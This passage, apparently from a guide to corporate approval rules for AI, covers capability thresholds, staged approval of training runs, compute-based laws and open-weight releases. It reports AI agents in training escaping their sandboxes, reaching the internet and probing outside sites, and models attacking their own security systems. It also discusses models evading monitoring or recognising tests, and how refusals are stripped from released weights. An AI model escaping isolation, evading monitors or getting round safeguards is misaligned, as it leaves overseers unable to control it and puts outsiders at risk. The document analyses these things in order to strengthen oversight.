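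An ordinary company could write its AI tiers in the same way. It might class a system as high risk if it uses health records, or if it can reject a customer without a person checking. A checklist will miss dangers that nobody thought of, so any reviewer should be able to move a project up a tier, but only a higher body should be able to move it down.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers use capability thresholds for dangers that depend on what a model can do. OpenAI starts by defining the size of the harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident. These figures closely follow California's SB-53, which also counts serious injuries. They are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.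 Neither framework states how likely such harm must be before OpenAI refuses to launch a model.

The company then describes abilities that could lead to this harm. Each of three areas has three tiers, and the upper two matter most for approval:

| Area | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
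| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of human control | Matches experts on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

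OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It has no detailed tiers for a fourth area, harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after launch may address that risk better than tests beforehand.

To place a model in a tier, staff first run automated tests with cutoff scores chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability. Experts may investigate a high score further before the company makes an overall judgement, because the score alone does not prove that the model has the ability. OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

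OpenAI also adds a safety margin. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anyone who wants to avoid the stronger safeguards therefore has to show that the model is below the threshold. As models improve, though, the company may be unable to show this for any of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes plans that already assumed each new model could reach the High level for hacking. If every new model is treated as High, that threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and the company has to rely on the next one up.

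In hacking and biology, tiers 2 and 3 closely match the levels that OpenAI calls High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A High rating in either area requires safeguards before launch, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. At both levels the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, whereas in most financial approval schedules, crossing a limit sends the decision to somebody more senior.

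### What changed when Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the hacking abilities of Astra, its unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

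OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Delays and extra computing like these give a developer a reason to rate its own models leniently.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its first in any area. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

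By then, OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

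OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for people who defend computer systems. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The rating clearly affected how OpenAI developed the model and planned to release it, but it is harder to tell whether the company followed its own rule. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it stopped some work on Astra but continued other work under stricter controls. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those controls were the new standard, but a literal reading of "halt" would have required all development to stop until the company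 had written the standard down.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising an update. The existing framework calls for a measure of how well each safeguard works and a minimum result. The September announcement gives Astra's results but not the minimums, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% passed easily or only just. OpenAI promised more detail in Astra's system card, the model's published safety report.

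The Hugging Face break-in exposed another weakness of capability thresholds, which protect people only if staff recognise early enough which models to test and monitor. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

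### Legal triggers and decisions that always go up

Laws can also set thresholds. A company may take on new duties when it trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, or when its product falls into a legal risk class. The company cannot change these thresholds, but the law often lets it choose who approves the decision internally. The matrix should therefore name someone, usually the general counsel, to determine whether the law applies, and a body that must approve the decision if it does.

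Companies also reserve some decisions for the board regardless of cost. Future plc's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025) includes any extension of the group's activities into new business or geographic areas, with no minimum value. Under that rule, a media company would need board approval to start selling an AI medical adviser, even if a pilot cost only £20,000. Under the NHSBT draft, every new policy proposal goes to the health department and the Treasury.

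A list works best for decisions that are rare, easy to recognise and hard to reverse. A large developer's weight releases usually fit that description. A list cannot include decisions that nobody foresaw, so PayPoint's *Matters Reserved for the Board* ends with an item covering any other matter the board chooses to decide.

### Splitting a decision to stay under the limit

Staff can avoid a money limit by dividing one purchase into several. Filip Palguta and Ján Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) examines a Czech reform that gave officials more freedom to choose bidders for public contracts below certain values. After the reform, contract values bunched just below those limits. Firms with anonymous owners won a larger share of the contracts just below the limits, which suggests that officials were not merely trying to save paperwork.

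Careful drafting makes it harder to split a deal to stay under a limit. Caledonia applies its £45 million limit to any "series of linked transactions". Surrey counts the total cost over a project's life, including associated contracts and tax. RDaSH's *Reservation of powers to the board of directors and scheme of delegation* requires the English health trust to add up a contract's cost over three years, or over its full length if that is longer. A £500,000-a-year AI contract would therefore count as £1.5 million and exceed the trust's £1.25 million limit. Headlam's 12-month rule seems easier to avoid, since a manager could sign an 11-month contract and then renew it.

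An AI developer can cross a capability threshold in small steps without anyone intending to avoid review. If it compares each update only with the previous version, ten small improvements may each look harmless. OpenAI reduces this risk by asking whether a model's abilities have materially changed since the last update to its risk report, so that small gains are counted together. For its most capable models, it decides at least every six months whether that report needs updating.

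### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

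The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for an attack, refusing the same request may inconvenience honest researchers without stopping a criminal. A careful developer could also lose customers to a careless one, leaving it without the money it needs for safety work.

The main objection is that the least careful company gains influence over everyone else's safeguards. Suppose a careful developer blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks only 60%. The careful developer could drop to 70% and still block more than the rival. The clause limits this decline because it does not allow OpenAI to fall to the rival's level. But OpenAI decides whether the added risk is meaningful, and small increases add up. If ten developers each add 5% of the original risk and each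 considers that too little to matter, the total risk rises by half.

Attackers also benefit from having more models to try, since a request that fails on one may work on another. If a rival later fixes its safeguards or withdraws its model, the framework does not require OpenAI to restore its earlier protections.

OpenAI's clause does not name a special approver for such a change. Anthropic's version 3.0 is better on this point because it requires approval from the board and the trust.

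### Rewriting the rules as models approach them

Both companies changed their frameworks in 2026, but in different directions. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped a promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports.

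Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the less careful ones in the lead. It had also struggled to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and believed no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* he saw the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

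OpenAI's August changes mostly added safeguards. Its framework had focused largely on the decision to launch a model, but Astra and the Hugging Face break-in showed that models could be dangerous during training and testing. As of 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Until it finishes, outsiders have to piece together the current rules from the 2025 text and a series of announcements.

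A company has good reason to revise a threshold when a model gets close to it, because that is when the company learns whether its tests work. That is also when a strict threshold is most burdensome. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company changed a threshold because of what it learned or to avoid the burden.

Thresholds shared by all developers would weaken the argument that rivals will not wait. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for common safety standards, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the company has not said where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Downes (2026),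 in a commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh for a first proposal, but the thresholds cannot stop any developer while they have no number or test attached.

Until developers agree on shared thresholds, each company's own rules for changing its framework matter a great deal. At PayPoint, a payments company, only the board can amend the delegation of authority. Moonpig Group's *Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026) requires the online card retailer's directors to approve the chief executive's spending limits. OpenAI's legal team oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company publishes important changes within 30 days, but its procedure does not require approval from the foundation's safety committee or the Irish board.

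An AI developer could adopt PayPoint's rule and add a restriction on when looser thresholds take effect. If executives proposed a looser threshold while a model was halfway through training, the board could approve it for future models but judge the current one by the old threshold. By contrast, the board could apply a stricter threshold immediately.

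## Approving the building of a foundation model

Most companies that need a foundation model can use someone else's. They can buy hosted access, or download a model with published weights and train it further on their own data. Training a new model from scratch is by far the most expensive option, and few companies outside the AI industry have a good reason to do it.

### What each choice costs

Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarise a million claims a year. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. In November 2025, Anthropic set the price of Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, hosted access would cost about $37,500 a year if the model read 5,000 tokens per claim and wrote 500. An agent that rereads each file several times would cost much more.

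Adapting a model can take little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers in its weights. The insurer would need about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of old claims. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the job would take about 300 chip-hours and cost about $750 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

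The larger cost is running the adapted model afterwards. Renting eight of these chips all year would cost about $175,000. On these figures, which exclude engineers' salaries, the insurer would need to process nearly five million claims a year before running its own model became cheaper than buying access.

Training a foundation model from scratch costs at least millions of dollars. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said the final training run of its 2024 model V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4 in 2025. An approver should ask for a budget that includes failed runs and experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

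### Two companies that wanted their own model

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a 50-billion-parameter model on financial documents and general text. In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Shijie Wu and colleagues report a budget of 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 an hour. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 scored up to 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. These scores don't measure what Bloomberg's engineers learned or any benefit from keeping data in-house. Still, a company that trains its own model has to expect general models to keep improving after its budget runs out.

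Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built Composer 2 by adapting Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, but did not mention this when it launched the product in March 2026. After a user spotted the connection, Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed it and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the original. Cursor got a specialised product without paying for the first stage of training, but had to admit publicly that it should have named the original model. An approver could have prevented this by asking what the company would tell customers about the model's origin.

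### What an ordinary company should settle first

The product team should first show that it needs more than hosted access. It can run a bought model on a few hundred real cases, measure the errors and estimate how much an adapted model would reduce them. If better instructions or access to the right documents would fix most errors, the company does not need to train anything.

Legal staff should then check whether the company may train on the data it has. An insurer, for example, may hold claims files lawfully but lack permission to train a model on them. Removing a file from a training set is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model.

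The approver also needs to know who will maintain the model. A company that runs its own model has to update it, repair it and watch for misuse, even after the engineers who built it have left. A provider of hosted access does much of this work but can raise its prices or retire the model. If the company has adapted a model on the provider's servers, it may be unable to move the adapted version elsewhere. An exit plan could therefore require the company to keep its training data and tests, and to try a second provider's model once a year.

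A reasonable matrix for an ordinary company would let a department head buy access to a hosted model within normal spending limits once privacy and security staff agree. The chief technology officer and general counsel could jointly approve adapting an existing model. Training a model from scratch would need the board's approval, because the company would be entering a new and expensive line of work.

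### Why one approval at the start is not enough

Before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Approving the build at the start commits the company to the full cost when it knows least about the result.

Suppose a training project costs $100 million and has an even chance of producing a model worth $180 million. Otherwise the model is worthless. If the company must commit all the money at the start, it should refuse, because it would lose $10 million on average:

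0.5 × $180 million − $100 million = −$10 million

Now suppose the company can spend $20 million, learn whether the model will succeed and only then decide whether to spend the other $80 million. On average it gains $30 million:

−$20 million + 0.5 × ($180 million − $80 million) = $30 million

Even if the early test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the average gain is $12 million.

At the second decision, on whether to continue, the company should compare the likely benefit with the $80 million it has yet to spend and ignore the $20 million it has already spent. This is difficult for whoever approved the project. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students gave more money to a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. A matrix can reduce this bias by requiring that someone who did not approve the start also agree to continue.

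Safety is another reason for developers to divide the approval. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an AI agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while staff are still training it or using it internally. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run, partly because it is less of a burden then. Redesigning a training environment on paper costs less than rebuilding it while thousands of rented chips sit idle.

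### Five gates from budget to release

Few companies publish a complete set of approval gates. The table gives one workable arrangement for a large developer, based on which departments normally have the evidence.

| Gate | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it | Who could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and computing contract | Cheaper alternatives, full cost, terms for delaying or cancelling | Finance, procurement and research | Board |
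| Start of training | Data rights, estimated computation, expected abilities, tests of isolation and monitoring | Research, legal and security | Chief executive, with agreement from the heads of safety and security |
| Continuation at checkpoints | Results against predictions, dangerous abilities, incidents, remaining cost | Research and safety | An executive outside the training team, with the head of safety |
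| Staff use | Tests of behaviour, the systems the model can reach, monitoring | Safety and security | Heads of safety and security |
| Outside release | Capabilities and safeguards reports, outside tests, plans for misuse | Safety, legal and product | Chief executive and a board safety committee |

A board should review the computing contract as carefully as the budget, because the contract can make the later gates useless. If the company in the earlier example had to pay the remaining $80 million whether or not it used the chips, stopping would save nothing. The board should ask whether the company can postpone the work, resell the capacity or use it for another model, and how much of the money it would lose by stopping at each gate.

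The team should write down what it expects the model to do before training starts, because otherwise the team can explain away almost any later result. Security staff need to test the isolated environment as well as describe it, since an agent may find a connection out that nobody remembered.

Bloomberg stopped training its model after it had processed about 80% of the planned text because its measured performance had levelled off. A developer also needs to pause training and investigate when a model does much better than predicted at something dangerous, even if the research team welcomes the result.

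The evidence at this stage should come from more than one method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists ways to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend: fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests let staff compare one checkpoint with the next, but a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Monitoring covers more realistic work, but it reveals a problem only after the model has started to misbehave.

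Staff use needs a separate gate because employees may give the model access it never had in training. A company can approve staff use in stages, for example by letting 50 engineers use the model for two weeks without access to customer data. At the last gate, approvers must still be able to stop a finished model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

Smaller developers can do less at each gate. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a published template, starts with cheap preliminary tests for companies whose models are less capable than the leading ones. A bank training a modest language model could use such tests to confirm that it needs no biological weapons specialist, and test more thoroughly if the results surprise it.

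### Laws that depend on computing power and revenue

Several laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its power. A company can estimate this amount in advance, so a governance matrix can require that the project go to legal staff or the board before training starts.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Unless it successfully argues that its model does not pose such a risk, it must test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

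California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning as well as the original training toward the threshold, and its revenue test covers the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A carmaker with $20 billion in sales would therefore face the heavier duties with its first model above the threshold, while a start-up that trained the same model would face them only after its revenue had passed $500 million.

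Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the big companies that train the most capable models.

| Law | Trigger | Date | What the matrix could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Legal review at half this amount; board approval before a run expected to cross it |
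| EU rule on modified models | Modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation | Duties since August 2025 | Legal review at a tenth; general counsel's approval above a third |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Board approval of the safety framework; incident reports to the state within 15 days |
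| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A named officer who can file an incident report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Board committee chooses the auditor and receives the report |

At the rent and chip speed assumed for the insurer, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $18 million and 10²⁶ about $180 million. Most boards would see spending of that size anyway. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model that can produce text as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, which would cost about $180,000. That classification brings documentation and copyright duties, and many executives can approve $180,000 alone.

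Legal review should start well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold because compute estimates can be wrong. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but reinforcement learning and generating training text could later push the total above it. The research team should therefore keep a running total and report it at every checkpoint.

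### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its new duties cover only the modification, so it would not have to document the original developer's training data. If it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

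Most ordinary adaptations fall far below the EU limit. The insurer's training on old claims would use about one fifteen-thousandth of the computation behind a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. But Robinson estimates that Cursor used about three times as much computation as the original developer, which is nine times the EU limit. A company that sold such a model in Europe would probably have a provider's duties, even if it had never trained a model from scratch.

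The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, and a small model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels. The legal threshold is useful because staff can check it in advance, but a company also needs thresholds based on what the model can do.

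SB 53 also supports requiring approval before staff use a model. Large developers must publish how they manage risk and, normally every three months, send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### How OpenAI moved its checks earlier

After models still in research broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then examined each workload separately before deciding whether it could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

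While OpenAI held back its largest planned run, staff used smaller runs to study model behaviour and test the safeguards. This is a sensible way to gather evidence for an approval decision, although a larger model may behave differently. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

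The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in Japanese by 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours later.

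The monitoring worked, but the right to pause a run offers no protection until someone uses it. If this alert had top priority, staff were about two hours late in meeting OpenAI's 30-minute deadline to dismiss it or pause the run.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on the wider pause on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents. The two accounts would both fit if OpenAI stopped one run on the 20th and the rest several days later.

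### Safety documentation before training continues

The September incident also tested OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), the safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

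A reviewer deciding whether to approve training should ask what happens if each assumption behind the approval fails. If the model's isolation from the internet fails, for example, somebody must be able to stop the model before it does much damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires a written justification for accepting a model's systemic risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. A developer could have those conditions stop training automatically, so that a confirmed internet connection cancels the approval.

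Eight days after the incident, OpenAI called for safety documentation but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI abilities are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft. This reason is fair, but OpenAI has not promised that every document will meet that standard.

In November, OpenAI described reviews of both the model and its safeguards, held before staff use the model and again before its release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

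During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI therefore first tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it, and adds filters against hacking and biological misuse. Before releasing a model outside the company, OpenAI runs wider safety tests, and third parties also test the most capable models.

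OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. In September, though, most of the delay came before anyone acted to stop the run, so a faster system would have saved little time.

### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI has not publicly named the person or body that ordered either pause. Its August statement says "we" paused training, and its September report says "we" stopped the affected run and then decided to pause the rest. Micah Carroll, who leads preparedness work on self-improving AI, announced on X that the most capable models would remain stopped until OpenAI had strengthened its systems, but his post does not show that he made the decision.

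| Pause | Who announced it | Who ordered it | Known condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Not public | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI and Carroll | Not public | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the system |

Neither announcement says whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause or whether the foundation's committee approved one. It is also unclear who allowed training to restart. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, but did not say who had to be confident.

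Who decides to restart a training run is probably more important to settle than who decides to stop it. Almost anyone can justify a pause after an agent escapes, but after a week of idle chips the training team will be eager to resume. A developer could require the head of security and an executive outside the training team to approve the restart, regardless of who stopped the run. If they disagreed, the run would stay stopped until the board's safety committee decided.

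## Approving the release of model weights

A company that hosts a model can check who opens an account, filter requests and answers, keep logs and cut off anyone who misuses the service. It loses all these controls when it publishes the weights. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the company cannot see what they do, and pass copies to anyone. If somebody later finds a dangerous flaw, the company can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working.

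The size of the files is only a minor obstacle to using them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the news site Forkast reports that they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. To run the model, holding the weights in memory takes 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the rent of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed for the insurer, the chips would cost $45 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford.

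Released weights keep some protection because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is easy to remove. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal calculations, so anyone with the weights can cancel it out. An attacker can also train the model further on examples of answers that comply with dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards when they adapt a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

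### What the model can do after others alter it

An attacker will alter the model before using it, so tests of the model as released are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The safety team therefore has to alter the model as an attacker would and test that version.

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Chief executive Sam Altman had postponed their release on 11 July, about a week before it was due, without setting a new date. He said the company needed more safety tests, and that nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

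Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they used exercises in which the model had to break into practice systems and find hidden text.

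The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. gpt-oss may have helped slightly more with biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model had not reached High. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

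This is good evidence for an approver because the test assumed a capable attacker with OpenAI's own training tools and expertise. It is weaker as a forecast because attackers can keep the weights for years and apply methods that did not exist in 2025. A few days before the release, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the delay might set an important precedent, but noted that the testing was voluntary and that OpenAI was applying its own standard without outside oversight.

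Thinking Machines, an American developer, used a similar test for Inkling, whose weights it published in July 2026. Its account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, says refusals cannot count as a lasting safeguard, so staff trained versions of the model that would comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of human control.

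Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A smaller model is usually less capable, but more people can afford to run it, so the release of its weights should be approved separately.

Thinking Machines gives its conclusions without the scores behind them. Inkling's model card, which describes the model and its tests, was also much shorter than the programmer Simon Willison expected from an American lab (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*). The board of a company in this position should see the scores even if the public does not.

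For an ordinary company, releasing weights is more likely to leak data than to help someone build weapons. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and anyone who has the weights can probe it as often as they like without being noticed. Before releasing any weights, an insurer that fine-tuned a model on claims files should test whether outsiders could extract names or diagnoses. The release should not be approved without that test.

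### What the release adds to models already available

Thinking Machines relied heavily on the marginal-risk argument when it published Inkling, and so did Moonshot when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at breaking into software as training went on, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an AI-assisted summary of the company's announcement. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code it had chosen.

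Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to slightly below it. That fits Moonshot's stated principle that open weights should not advance the limits of hacking ability. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the extra training added far more ability than the cuts removed. An outsider could also train the model on security material to try to restore what Moonshot removed. An approver should ask how much that would cost and how well the restored model would perform.

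Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It offered hosted access on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Outside evidence on its claim came about five weeks later, when the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute had tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and neither completed the hardest network.

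This result is slightly at odds with Moonshot's claim to be behind, although the company may have had other closed models in mind. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and it says the gap has broadly held. By the time AISI published the finding, it was too late to keep the weights private.

A deeper problem with comparing a model to existing open models is that the baseline can only rise, because nobody can recall earlier releases. Small increases add up, as they can under OpenAI's clause on rivals. A company should therefore also set an absolute limit. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, checking both whether the altered model reached the High threshold and how it compared with its rivals.

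### Which licence applies

The licence affects what the company earns more than it affects safety. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells the model as a service and has more than $20 million in annual sales must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may take up to 30% of the revenue, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). A hosting firm with $50 million in annual sales could owe as much as $15 million a year if the full rate applied to all its sales. Alibaba was planning similar terms for its Qwen3.8-Max model in August 2026.

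A company can enforce licence terms against a hosting firm with an address and a bank account, but it has little hope of enforcing a ban on misuse against an anonymous attacker. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. When judging residual risk, the approver should not count a prohibition in the licence as a safeguard.

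The choice of licence can also change the company's legal duties. The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that charges for use or restricts large users generally does not qualify. A start-up whose model poses no systemic risk might therefore lose the exemption by adding a revenue-sharing clause.

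The general counsel should settle the licence before anyone uploads the weights, because people who have downloaded a model under a permissive licence can usually keep using it on those terms. If the company built on someone else's model, the original licence may limit the terms it can offer.

### What the company gains and gives up

Publishing weights can attract users, outside improvements and demand for the company's other products. It also lets competitors host the same model without paying for its training. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on what else the company sells.

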